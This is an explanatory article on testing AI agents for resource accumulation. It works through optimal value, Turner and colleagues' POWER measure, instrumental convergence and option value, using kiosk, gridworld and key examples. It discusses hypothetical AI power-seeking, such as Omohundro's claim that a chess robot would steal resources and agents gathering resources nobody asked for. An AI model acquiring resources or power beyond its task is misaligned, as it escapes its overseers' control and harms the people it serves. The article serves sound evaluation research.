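# Measuring whether accumulating resources pays in an environment: average optimal value, attainable utility and planner baselines

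## Why a test for accumulation must know whether accumulation pays

AI safety researchers often want to know whether an AI agent, a program that pursues a task through a series of actions, gathers money, access rights or tools that nobody asked it to. They usually test this in a sandbox, a contained simulated environment that may be as small as a grid of squares or as large as a working computer system. A resource is anything the agent can hold that changes which later actions are open to it. Accumulation means acquiring or keeping more of a resource than the current step of the task uses. The meaning of a test result depends partly on the sandbox, because accumulation helps in some environments and is useless in others. Researchers can often calculate whether it helps, or at least put bounds on how much.

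*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language-model agents a simulated vending machine to run. Each agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders stock from wholesalers by email and sets the prices. The run ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. In the run with the highest net worth, the agent finished with no more cash than it had at the start. It had spent its takings on stock, and its store of unsold products grew during the run.

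That log shows no cash reserve, but this doesn't establish that the agent has no tendency to build one. Under the simulation's rules, the agent may have had no use for cash beyond the price of its next order and the few dollars needed to cover the fee. The final score adds up the agent's cash, the cash still in the machine and the unsold stock at its wholesale price, so a dollar of stock counts for as much as a dollar in hand. Even the growing stock is hard to interpret. Backlund and Petersson suspect some mismanagement, since the agent ordered new products when the machine ran low although it still had supplies in storage. The log can't settle these questions because it covers only what the agent did, and the answers depend on what the agent would have earned by doing something else.

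### Four combinations

Accumulation either pays in a given sandbox or does not, and the agent either accumulates or does not.

| | The agent accumulates | The agent does not accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| **Accumulation pays** | Competent work on the task would look like this. So would a liking for the resource itself. | The agent has no tendency to accumulate, or something restrains it, or it lacked the skill to see the benefit. |
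| **Accumulation does not pay** | The task gives no reason for it. The agent may value the resource itself, carry over a habit from its training, or misjudge the environment. | Almost any agent would act this way. The result rules out only a pull strong enough to outweigh the cost. |

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how much it matters to know whether accumulation pays. Suppose that where a reserve pays, an agent with a tendency to accumulate useful resources builds one 90% of the time, and an agent without the tendency builds one 10% of the time. Where a reserve does not pay, both kinds of agent build one 5% of the time. The absence of a reserve in a shop's log is then nine-to-one evidence against the tendency if reserves pay in that shop, and no evidence either way if they do not. A researcher who does not know which kind of shop it was, and thinks both equally likely,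 has to average the two cases. The probability of seeing no reserve becomes 0.925 without the tendency and 0.525 with it, a ratio of less than two to one.

### A shop small enough to solve

Calculating exactly what a reserve is worth requires a model of the environment. The standard model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

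Suppose an agent runs a kiosk with three states: open without a reserve, open with a reserve, and shut. Every morning that it is open, the kiosk has 10 to pay out to its owner. On a morning without a reserve, the agent can either pay out all 10 or pay out 2 and save 8 as a reserve. On a morning with a reserve, it pays out all 10 and has nothing to decide. Each night the freezer has a one-in-ten chance of breaking. If it breaks, an agent with a reserve spends it on the repair and opens the next morning without one. An agent without a reserve cannot repair the freezer, and the kiosk shuts for good.

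A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The only two policies here are always saving and never saving. A reward function expresses the goal by assigning a number to each state or outcome; in the kiosk, that number is the day's payout. The discount rate, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each day of delay. At γ = 0.9, a payout of 10 tomorrow counts as 9 today. An agent with γ near 1 is far-sighted.

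An agent that never saves expects each further payout to shrink by 0.9 for the delay and by another 0.9 for the chance that the kiosk has shut. Its total is 10 / (1 − 0.81), or 52.6. For an agent that always saves, write V for the value of a morning without a reserve. A morning with a reserve is worth V + 8, since the only difference is the 8 that the agent need not put aside. So

V = 2 + 0.9 × [0.9 × (V + 8) + 0.1 × V],

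which gives V = 84.8. An equation of this kind, which expresses value today through value tomorrow, is a Bellman equation. The better of the two results, 84.8, is the optimal value of the state: the most discounted reward that any policy can expect from there under the given goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat optimal value as a measure of an agent's ability to achieve a goal, and the average of it over many goals as the basis for a measure of power.

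Consider a second kiosk that differs only in that its freezer never breaks. Never saving is worth 100 there and saving is worth 92, so keeping a reserve wastes 8. The first kiosk's freezer also doesn't break in nearly half of all weeks, and in those weeks an agent that never saves produces the same log in both kiosks. Yet never saving is optimal only in the second kiosk, while in the first the agent gives up more than a third of the value it could expect.

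### Means and ends

The kiosk's reward function does not mention the reserve, so an agent pursuing that reward builds one as a means. Turner and colleagues call an action instrumental to an objective when it helps achieve that objective. An agent could instead want money for its own sake, and it would then save even in the kiosk with the unbreakable freezer.

Scoring rules can easily blur the difference between accumulating a resource as a means and accumulating it as the goal. In *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version of its vending simulation, Andon Labs instructs the agent that only its bank balance after a year counts. An agent that accumulates cash there is following instructions, so its balance is poor evidence of any tendency to accumulate resources as a means. Cash also buys stock during the year, so it is both a means and the goal. Stock is a cleaner case in this version because unsold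 products are worth nothing by the last day, so they are useful only as a means of making sales. In the original version, they keep their wholesale value to the end. A test for accumulation as a means works best on a resource that the score leaves out.

### Where the idea comes from

Omohundro (2007) introduced the claim that very different goals call for the same means to the AI literature in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", which are tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One of these is a drive to acquire resources. In a talk on the same argument, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that even a chess-playing robot would try to steal resources, though nobody gave it the goal of gathering matter or energy, because more resources help an agent do better "for almost all goals".

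Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its usual name and wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would make an agent more likely to reach its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. He pointed out that people have no drive to file a tax return, even though filing one helps them with most of their aims.

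The thesis is worded to cover situations as well as goals, and a sandbox is a single situation, so the thesis can be true in general while the resource in a particular sandbox is useless. Bostrom described cases in which acquisition is not worthwhile. An agent without the technology to acquire resources easily, or to turn them into something useful, may often find that acquiring them is not worth the investment, and an agent that starts late may find that rivals have taken everything. What an agent must give up to acquire resources matters a great deal in his account. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources without limit, to check its count again and again, as long as it gave up nothing relevant by doing so. The thesis is open to argument even as a general claim, and the philosopher Gallow has used decision theory to examine it for agents whose basic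 desires are selected at random.

Economists had been studying a related question since the 1970s: what is it worth to keep an option open? Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, looked at activities with uncertain environmental costs. In the version of their model that Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out, a decision maker can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods. Development is irreversible, and the uncertainty about later benefits clears up at the start of the second period. Preserving the land now has an option value:

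option value = E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop]).

Here E is the expected value, and the terms in brackets are the benefits in the second period. The first part is the expected benefit to someone who learns the facts before choosing, and the second is the expected benefit to someone who has to choose on the basis of averages. The difference is never negative, because a person who learns first can always make the same choice they would have made without the facts.

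In a forest example from OECD's *Quasi-option value*, preserving the forest in both periods yields 320 if it turns out to be very valuable and 60 if it does not. Preserving it now and developing it later yields 140 in either case. At even odds, someone who learns which is true before deciding whether to develop gets 320 or 140, which averages 230. Someone who has to fix the plan in advance does best by preserving throughout, which averages 190, so the option to decide later is worth 40.

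The reserve is worth that much only under two conditions. Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only if the decision maker expects to learn something by waiting and can still act on it. The kiosk meets both conditions because the agent finds out each night whether the freezer has broken, and the reserve lets it respond. In a sandbox where nothing unexpected happens and the task never changes, a resource may open up any number of further actions and still have no option value. The opposite mistake, undervaluing a reserve, is also common. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, replaced uncertain benefits with their averages before choosing. A test designer who calculates a reserve's value from one typical course of events does the same, and will usually underestimate it.

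*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies choices between menus, from which a person will later pick one item. A person with a preference for flexibility considers a menu at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it. They may also strictly prefer a menu of fish and chicken to either dish alone, which would make no sense if they already knew which one they would want. Kreps proved that such choices fit a person who is uncertain about their own future tastes. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility*, a later paper in this tradition, extends the idea to repeated decisions such as how much to save. Its representations take the form of Bellman equations, which also define optimal value in an MDP.

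However, decision makers do not always want more options. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) models one who may prefer to commit to a smaller menu because they face scrutiny in hindsight.

### What "ground truth" means

The ground truth in a test for accumulation is how much the resource would have helped, if at all. This is a fact about the environment, but it depends on the set of goals, the time horizon and the level of skill assumed, so the researcher has to state all three.

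A change in any of them can reverse the answer in the kiosk. An owner who only wants the kiosk open for as many days as possible should always want a reserve, while an owner who hopes it will close should never want one. Turner and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the only goals under consideration reward sitting in a dead end, so the dead end counts as the position with the most power. Changing the horizon can also reverse the answer. Suppose the owner counts all payouts equally, the business ends on a fixed date, and any leftover reserve is lost. With four days to go, saving that morning yields 31.6 and paying everything out yields 34.4. With five days to go, saving is slightly better, at 41.1 against 41.0.

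A reserve helps only an agent that can use it, so one that helps a perfect player may do nothing for the agent under test. In the earlier example with γ = 0.9, if the agent gets the repair done in time only one time in four, even with the money in hand, saving is worth 50.6, less than the 52.6 from never saving. Real agents can fall far short of ideal play. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an estimate of roughly $63,000 a year for a strong human strategy, while the best average on Andon Labs' leaderboard is about $15,500. In *AutoVend* (2026), another simulated vending business, four of five agents did worse than a rule-based baseline.

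A given agent may not save in the kiosk, even though saving is optimal there. Turner and colleagues prove results about optimal policies and leave extending them to learned policies for future work. Bostrom likewise warns that an agent's behaviour can be hard to predict even when the agent recognises the convergent reasons that apply to it.

The calculation counts only what the reward function includes, so it also can't be used to judge whether saving is morally acceptable. If the reward function counted only payouts to the owner, the value of saving would be 84.8 even if the kiosk agent filled its reserve by short-changing customers, or if the owner had forbidden all reserves.

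## Average optimal value: computing the power of a state

The kiosk's value of 84.8 applies to a single goal, the owner's payouts. Bostrom's thesis is about a wide range of goals, so checking it in a particular environment requires a measure that covers many goals. A researcher can calculate a state's optimal value for each of many goals and average the results.

Turner and colleagues build their measure this way, starting from a view in philosophy on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Write V*(s) for the optimal value of state s under one goal. A goal distribution is the set of goals under consideration, with the weight that each one gets. The average optimal value of a state is

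average optimal value(s) = E[V*(s)],

where E is the average over goals drawn from the distribution.

The agent in this formula knows its goal and follows the best policy for it. Only the researcher is uncertain about the goal. The formula resembles the first half of the option value formula, in which the decision maker learns the facts before choosing. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that had to fix its policy before learning its goal would then expect 0.5 per step, wherever it started. Any expected reward above 0.5 per step comes from being able to choose a policy that suits the goal.

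### From average optimal value to POWER

Average optimal value has two drawbacks as a measure of power. The first is that it includes the reward of the state the agent is already in, which the agent can't change. Suppose every goal in the distribution gives a reward of 1 for standing on a trapdoor and 0 for everything else, and the trapdoor is opening under the agent. The state has an average optimal value of 1, although the agent can earn no further reward.

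The other drawback is that average optimal value usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because a far-sighted agent adds up more and more future rewards. A steady reward of 0.5 per step is worth 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. Turner and colleagues correct both problems in a measure they call POWER:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the current reward. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ divides by that total, which turns the sum into a weighted average, so POWER is a reward per step. A POWER of 0.6 means that an agent starting from the state can expect a reward of 0.6 per step from the next step on, averaged over goals, with earlier steps counting for more.

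POWER changes continuously with γ, so it has a definite value at γ = 0 and γ = 1, where the formula breaks down. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) shows that POWER equals the expected reward of the best next step at γ = 0, and the best average reward the agent can sustain in the long run at γ = 1.

The measure is mainly useful for comparisons. Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average. They set no level of POWER at which an action counts as power-seeking in itself.

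Thorstad (2026) writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that most later theorems about power-seeking build on this model. He distinguishes two claims within Bostrom's thesis, first that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, and second that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. POWER bears only on the first claim. Thorstad illustrates the difference with money, which would help him with many of his goals. He would not rob a bank to get it, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

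### Three small states

Turner and colleagues illustrate the measure with three states, under goals that give each state an independent, uniformly distributed reward between 0 and 1.

The first state is a dead end, where the agent can only stay and collect the same reward at every step. That reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so it averages 1/2, and the POWER of the dead end is 1/2 at every γ.

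The second state is fully open. The agent can stay there or move to a neighbouring state and stay in that one, so it can collect the better of the two rewards forever. The better of two uniform draws is below a number v only if both draws are, which has probability v². Its density is 2v, and its mean is the integral of 2v² from 0 to 1, so the state has a POWER of 2/3. By the same reasoning, the best of n draws has a mean of n/(n + 1).

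The third state is partly open. The agent can stay or move to a neighbour, but from the neighbour it has to come straight back. If the neighbour has the lower reward, the agent stays where it is. If the neighbour has the higher reward, the agent alternates between the two. In both cases it gets the better of the two rewards on the first, third and fifth steps, and the reward of its original state on the steps in between. These average 2/3 and 1/2. Each in-between step comes one step later, so its weight is smaller by a factor of γ, and

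POWER = (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ).

The table gives both measures at two discount rates.

| State | Average optimal value, γ = 0.9 | Average optimal value, γ = 0.99 | POWER, γ = 0.9 | POWER, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 5.00 | 50.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Partly open | 5.79 | 58.29 | 0.588 | 0.584 |
| Fully open | 6.50 | 66.50 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Average optimal value grows about tenfold from one discount rate to the other, while POWER hardly changes. The three states rank in the same order on both measures, but that order depends on the goal distribution.

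### Calculating POWER by sampling

An exact calculation for a larger environment has to divide the space of goals by which policy is optimal, and then average over each part. Turner notes this may be difficult. It is easier in some tree-like environments, where the agent chooses between branches with independent rewards. In one of Turner's examples, an agent chooses among three states. Two have uniform rewards, and the third has a reward distributed like the better of two uniform draws. The best of the three is then distributed like the best of four uniform draws, so the POWER is 4/5. Turner and colleagues also provide code that computes POWER for small deterministic environments.

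Elsewhere, the practical method is to sample goals:

1. Draw a goal from the distribution. Under the uniform distribution, this means giving every state an independent random reward between 0 and 1.
2. Find V* for that goal by value iteration. Start with a value of 0 for every state. Then replace each state's value with its reward plus γ times the highest expected next value that any action offers. Repeat until the values settle.
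3. Calculate ((1 − γ)/γ) × (V*(s) − R(s)) for each state of interest.
4. Repeat with fresh goals and average the results for each state.
5. Report the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of goals.

Value iteration takes longer for far-sighted agents. With rewards between 0 and 1, 67 passes through the states are enough to guarantee an error in POWER below 0.001 at γ = 0.9, but the same guarantee takes 689 passes at γ = 0.99. Stopping too early underestimates every state's POWER. The standard error does not include this bias, because it only measures random variation from sampling goals.

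Turner gives a bound on that sampling error. For n sampled goals with rewards between b and c, the probability that the estimate is off by ε or more is at most

2 × exp(−2nε² / (c − b)²).

For rewards between 0 and 1, sampling 18,445 goals guarantees an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence. The number of states does not appear in the formula, so a large environment needs no more sampled goals than a small one, although each goal takes longer to solve. The bound is conservative. In the fully open state, the standard deviation across goals is 0.236, so the usual standard error calculation gives about 2,100 goals for the same precision.

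One run of value iteration gives the value of every state for a sampled goal, so a researcher can use the same goals for all states. The best way to compare two states is to subtract their values goal by goal and calculate the standard error from the differences. Neighbouring squares of a grid tend to have high or low values under the same goals, so the estimated difference between them is usually much less noisy than either square's average alone.

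### The range of POWER

POWER cannot exceed the expected value of the highest reward in the environment. Turner and colleagues prove that a state reaches this maximum if the agent can get from it to any state in one step and can stay in any state. With uniform rewards and n states, the maximum is n/(n + 1). The minimum is the average reward, 1/2, and a state has it when the agent has no choices that affect where it goes.

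The maximum POWER depends on the number of states, so figures from different environments are hard to compare. A POWER of 0.8 is the highest possible in an environment with four states but unremarkable in one with 200. Even dividing the same room into larger or smaller squares will change the figures.

Turner also gives a tighter upper bound that needs no sampling. It depends on how many states the agent could be in after exactly one step, two steps and so on, and assumes that the agent gets the best reward among those states at each step. On a 3×3 grid where the agent can move to an adjacent square or stay put, an agent in a corner has 3 possible positions after one step, 6 after two, 8 after three and 9 after four. An agent in the centre has 5 after one step and 9 after two. At γ = 0.9, the bounds are 0.880 for the corner and 0.893 for the centre. The true values are lower because the agent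 can't always move from the best square at one step to the best square at the next.

### What the agent can easily get later

Two states that can reach each other in one step, with certainty, have nearly the same POWER if the agent is far-sighted. Turner and colleagues prove that the difference is at most

(c − b) × (1 − γ),

where c − b is the range of possible rewards. The argument is short. An agent in the worse state can spend one step moving to the better one. It earns at least b during that step and then has all the options of the better state. Its POWER is therefore at least (1 − γ) × b + γ × (POWER of the better state), which falls short of the better state's POWER by no more than the bound.

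For rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible difference is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Repeating the argument for states k steps apart gives a bound of (c − b) × (1 − γᵏ). At γ = 0.99, states ten steps apart can differ by at most 0.096.

Suppose a sandbox contains a key hanging beside a locked door, and the agent can pick it up or put it back at any time. A far-sighted agent gains very little POWER by taking the key early, even if the door leads to most of the building, because an agent without the key can still pick it up and reach the same rooms one step later. An agent that leaves the key gives up almost nothing, so its restraint is weak evidence about its tendencies.

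Dividing by the length of the future does not account for this. In total discounted reward, excluding the current reward, the better state's advantage is at most γ × (c − b), which is less than one step's worth of reward however long the future is. Irreversible differences, by contrast, grow with the length of the future. The gap in average optimal value between the fully open state and the dead end is 1.5 at γ = 0.9 and 16.5 at γ = 0.99, because the dead end's lack of options lowers the agent's average reward at every step.

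Turner shows that if every state can eventually reach every other, all states have exactly the same POWER in the limit γ = 1. An agent that doesn't discount can lose POWER only by permanently losing access to something.

A compulsory delay has a similar effect. If an agent has to pass through a corridor before it has any choices, its POWER at the start is a weighted mean of the average reward and the POWER at the far end, where the weight on the latter is γ raised to the number of steps. Adding ten such steps before the fully open state lowers POWER from 0.667 to 0.558 at γ = 0.9, but only to 0.651 at γ = 0.99.

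These results assume that the agent can always get the resource later. A deadline, a risk of breakdown or a rival who might take the key first can make acquiring the resource early valuable again.

The kiosk example shows why POWER should not be read as the worth of a resource. Under uniform rewards for being in each of its three states, at γ = 0.9, POWER is 0.63 without the reserve and 0.56 with it. An agent without a reserve can choose whether to save that morning, and if it does, it is just as safe that night as an agent that already had one. The agent with a reserve has no choice to make until a breakdown uses up the reserve. If the rules let it give the reserve away in the morning, the two states would have equal POWER. The 8 that the agent must put aside does not affect this result, because the rewards depend only on the state, not on payouts. Measuring what the reserve is worth requires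 a comparison that holds the rest of the state fixed and counts the cost of saving.

### Agents that do not know the best policy

POWER assumes that the agent will find the optimal policy for any goal. Turner and colleagues point out that this can give odd results. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to conclude that a person buying a ticket has the power to win.

In their example, an agent has an astronomically large number of actions and can enter a left-hand or a right-hand state. From the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. The right has three final states, but only one action leads to each of the first two, and all the others lead to the third. With uniform rewards, POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions. In practice, that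 agent can reach only the third final state from the right, with an expected reward of 1/2, so the left is the more powerful position for it.

Turner and colleagues handle such cases by replacing the optimal policy with the one the agent would follow for each goal. Under this measure, an agent can gain power by learning even if the environment stays the same. For an agent at the start with γ = 1, POWER is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it can reach the three easy final states, and 5/6 if it learns to reach all five.

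This version fits real agents better, but computing it takes much more information. Besides a model of the environment, which is all the standard calculation needs, the researcher must know what the agent would do under every sampled goal, including goals nobody has ever given it.

### POWER on grids and mazes

In October 2022, Gladstone AI released POWERplay, an open-source tool for estimating the POWER of states in an MDP. The company had already used it for early single-agent and multi-agent experiments. The single-agent experiments used gridworlds, in which an agent can move to an adjacent open cell or stay where it is. Each sampled goal gave every cell a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and value iteration found the optimal policy.

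On a 3×3 grid, POWER was higher in the centre than in the corners. An agent in the bottom-left corner needs four steps to reach the top-right corner, while no cell is more than two steps from the centre. If the agent looks only one step ahead (γ = 0), it gets the best of 3 cells from a corner, 4 from the middle of a side and 5 from the centre, so POWER is exactly 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6.

The next experiment used a maze. At γ = 0.01, POWER was lowest in dead ends, higher in corridors and highest at junctions. It was about the same at all junctions, wherever they were. The one-step calculation explains this pattern too. Counting the agent's own cell, a dead end offers 2 cells, a corridor 3 and a three-way junction 4, which gives values of 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5.

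At γ = 0.99, the location of a junction affected its POWER. Two junctions each offered four choices, counting staying put. The bottom-right corner of the maze was at least 10 steps from the first, while every cell was within 7 steps of the second. The short-sighted agent (γ = 0.01) had about equal POWER at both, but the far-sighted agent (γ = 0.99) had more at the second. As γ rose from 0.01 to 0.99, the high values shifted from scattered junctions to the area around a few cells near the centre of the maze. The same shift appeared on a 220-cell grid with an irregular layout.

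The differences at high γ are small, however. No cell in the maze is more than 7 steps from the second junction, so at γ = 0.99 no cell's POWER can be more than 0.068 below that junction's. An animation of the shift scaled its colours to the highest and lowest values in each frame, which makes small gaps look as big as large ones. The experiments are good evidence about which cells a far-sighted agent would find most useful on average, but much weaker evidence that it would strongly tend to move to those cells, since it can walk to them whenever it needs to.

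POWER rose with γ throughout these grids because the agent can stay in any cell. It can settle in the best place it has found, so giving more weight to future reward never lowers POWER. In other environments, POWER can fall as γ rises. In the partly open state, for example, the agent can't remain at the neighbour, and POWER falls from 2/3 at γ = 0 to 7/12 at γ = 1.

POWERplay lets users define their own MDPs and policies through a Python interface, run the calculations on their own computers and plot the results. It includes pre-computed examples and functions that reproduce the figures from the experiments. Gladstone AI said it hoped a graduate student with some Python experience could begin reproducing the experiments within an hour and have new results within a week. It also extended the definition of POWER to some situations with more than one agent.

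Users of any such tool must choose what counts as a state, and this choice can determine the result. Suppose an agent is locked in a room with a keypad that does nothing. If the state includes only the agent's location, the room is a dead end with a POWER of 1/2. If the state also includes every key the agent has ever pressed, each press leads to a new state with its own random reward. The agent in the room then has as much POWER as an agent roaming the building with the same number of choices per step. Most of the sampled goals now reward particular sequences of key presses. A researcher who wants POWER to reflect access to rooms and tools should leave histories like this out of the state, or use a goal distribution that ignores them.

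## From the power of a state to the worth of a resource

In the kiosk with the breakable freezer, a morning that starts with a reserve is worth 8 more than the same morning without one. This understates the reserve's value to the business, because an agent without a reserve can still buy one that morning for 8. If the rules forbid saving, so that the only reserve the agent can ever have is one it starts with, its morning is worth 77.6 with the reserve and 52.6 without it, a difference of 24.9. This is also the break-even price of a repair. If a repair cost x, always saving would be worth 100 − 1.9x, which falls to 52.6, the value of never saving, when x reaches 24.9. An agent that could borrow the money should therefore pay up to 24.9 for a repair.

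Measuring a resource's worth therefore requires comparing two otherwise identical states, one where the agent has the resource and one where it neither has the resource nor can acquire it. The worth is the average optimal value of the first state minus that of the second. The break-even point is the delay, price or risk at which acquiring the resource is no longer worthwhile.

A resource's worth can't be negative if holding it leaves the agent all its old policies at their old values. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains, adding new policies under this condition cannot lower the best expected value the agent can attain, though it may not raise it. A crate that the agent can't put down and that blocks a narrow corridor fails the condition, so its worth can be negative.

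*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) proves a related result for decision trees. An agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose a branch that offers everything the other branch does and something more. Tarsney quotes Gallow's objection that "cost-free" abilities are harmless by definition, so proving it tells us little. He replies that idealised results can still be informative, but accepts that almost every real choice involves a trade-off. The calculation therefore has to include what the agent gives up to acquire a resource.

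### Four cells and a key

In a simple example, an agent stands in a hall with two open end cells and can enter either one immediately. Fetching a key and coming back takes d steps, and the key opens two more end cells. Once the agent enters an end cell, it stays there and collects that cell's reward at every step. It earns nothing while travelling. The four cells' rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

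All values below are per step, meaning total discounted reward multiplied by 1 − γ. On this scale, a cell with reward r is worth r to an agent that enters it now and c × r to one that first makes a d-step trip to fetch the key, where c = γᵈ. A five-step trip gives c = 0.95 at γ = 0.990 and c = 0.8 at γ = 0.956.

The best of n uniform rewards averages n/(n + 1). An agent with the key can expect 4/5 and an agent that can never have the key 2/3, so the key is worth 4/5 − 2/3 = 2/15, or about 0.133. The length of the trip and the discount rate don't affect this number, but whether the agent should make the trip depends on both, and on what the agent knows when it decides.

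### Deciding before the goal is known

*Closure operators* (2022) compares two customers. Alice knows her own tastes, so she cares only about the best item on a menu. Bob does not know his yet, so he has the preference for flexibility that Kreps described.

Suppose the agent in the hall is in Bob's position. It must either set off for the key and complete the trip, or stay. Only then does it learn which cells have high rewards. Setting off yields 4/5 after a delay and staying yields 2/3 at once, so the average gain from setting off blind is

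blind gain = 4c/5 − 2/3.

The blind gain is positive when c is above 5/6 (about 0.833), which for a five-step trip means γ must be above 0.964. The gain is 0.093 at c = 0.95 and −0.027 at c = 0.8.

The break-even cost can also take other forms:

- As a delay, it is 1 step at γ = 0.9 and 18 steps at γ = 0.99.
- As a one-off price for a key that takes no time to get, it is the worth of the key in total discounted reward, which is 1.33 at γ = 0.9 and 13.3 at γ = 0.99.
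- As a risk of ruin, where the agent either gets the key at once or loses everything, it is one in six at any γ.

These thresholds depend on what the agent earns on the way. Turner and colleagues compare a state that leads straight to a choice between two final states with one that leads to a choice among three after a one-step wait. The state with the wait has more POWER when γ is above 2/3. In their example, the agent waits in a state with its own random reward, which averages 1/2. If waiting earned nothing, as travel does here, the threshold would rise to 8/9.

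Sometimes an agent can make the trip without losing any reward. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that receives tasks from a known distribution and has as much free time as it needs between them. If it can get from any state to any other, it should use that time to go to the state with the highest average optimal value. Even a very short-sighted agent in the hall should therefore fetch the key if it has free time before its next task. A test designer who leaves an agent idle before giving it a task makes acquisition much more attractive, perhaps without meaning to.

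Like option value, the blind gain depends on the agent learning something in time to act on it. If the agent never found out which cell was best, fetching the key would only delay its reward. *Decision Flexibility* (2013) includes the same condition in its definition of flexibility value, in which information arrives between a first commitment and a later revision.

### Deciding once the goal is known

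Most agents under test know their task from the start, so they are in Alice's position. Let A be the higher of the two open rewards and B the higher of the two locked ones. An agent that stays gets A. If A is higher than B, the key is no use to it. Otherwise, fetching the key yields cB, so the trip is worthwhile when cB is greater than A.

As the better of two uniform draws, A is below some number a with probability a². For a given B, the chance that the trip pays is therefore c²B². The density of B is 2b, so B² averages the integral of 2b³ from 0 to 1, which is 1/2. The share of goals for which acquiring the key is optimal is

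share of goals = c²/2.

When the trip pays, the agent gains cB − A. For a given B, averaging that gain over A, with zero wherever the trip does not pay, gives

∫ (cB − a) × 2a da = (cB)³/3, with a running from 0 to cB.

Since B³ averages 2/5, the opportunity to fetch the key adds

average gain from the option = 2c³/15.

At c = 1 the trip is free and the formula gives 2/15, the full worth of the key.

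| Question | Formula | c = 0.95 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much better off is an agent that has the key than one that can never get it? | 2/15 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| What does an agent gain on average by fetching the key before it knows its goal? | 4c/5 − 2/3 | 0.093 | −0.027 |
| For what share of goals should an agent that knows its goal fetch the key? | c²/2 | 45% | 32% |
| How much does being able to fetch the key add, on average, for an agent that knows its goal? | 2c³/15 | 0.114 | 0.068 |

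At c = 0.95, fetching the key raises the average reward even though staying is better for most goals. Fetching it increases reward by an average of 0.253 for 45% of goals and reduces it by an average of only 0.038 for the other 55%. The loss cannot exceed 0.05 for any goal, because an agent that fetches the key needlessly still has its old options a few steps later. A researcher who saw only the positive blind gain might expect nearly every competent agent to take the key, and would misinterpret the behaviour of the majority that rightly leave it.

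The opposite mistake is possible at c = 0.8. Always fetching the key is then a bad rule, but fetching it is the right choice for nearly a third of the goals, and having the option still adds 0.068. *RAISE* (2026), which studies when an additional signal is worth acquiring for a language-model system, contains a simpler example. Acquiring the signal gains a fixed amount in half the cases and loses the same amount in the other half, so the average gain is zero if the system always acquires it and half the fixed amount if it does so only when the signal helps.

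The option value formula from environmental economics measures how much an agent gains by learning the goal before deciding. At c = 0.95, an agent that learns the goal first expects 0.781 and one that must decide without knowing it expects 0.760, a gain of 0.021. The gain is 0.068 at c = 0.8 and is largest, at 0.077, at the break-even point of c = 5/6, where an agent that doesn't know the goal has no reason to prefer either choice.

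### When seeking POWER is a detour

Turner and colleagues use a small environment to show that optimal policies do not always seek POWER. An agent can go north, to a state from which it can reach any of three resting states, or north-east, to a state from which it can reach only two of those three. With uniform rewards and a far-sighted agent (γ approaching 1), POWER is 3/4 in the north and 2/3 in the north-east. Yet going north is optimal with probability 1/3, and going north-east with probability 2/3.

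The three resting states are equally likely to be the best. Only an agent whose best state is the one missing from the north-east has a reason to go north, because going north is a detour on the way to either of the other two.

The averages come out the other way because the gains are much larger than the losses. The third of goals that favour going north gain 1/4 per step on average, which is 1/12 across all goals, exactly the difference in POWER. The other two-thirds lose only through a delay, which hardly matters to a far-sighted agent. Turner and colleagues compare the probability of being optimal to a median and POWER to a mean. The probability of being optimal counts each goal equally, however much that goal gains or loses.

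### Risky acquisitions and all-purpose resources

Tarsney points out that an agent may give something up or take a risk to get a larger set of options. In the hall, a risk of ruin has the same effect as a delay. If the trip has probability p of ending with no reward, then c = (1 − p) × γᵈ, and the formulas do not change. A trip that takes no time but carries a one-in-five risk of ruin is a bad bet for an agent that does not know its goal, but it is the right choice for 32% of goals. At a nine-in-ten risk, it is the right choice for only 0.5%.

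Tarsney leaves such calculations to future work. He would most like to know how likely an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is small and failure would bring large losses. He thinks the difficulty is justifying a particular distribution of goals and particular losses. The uniform rewards in the hall have no such justification, so the 0.5% illustrates the method and is not an estimate for any real agent.

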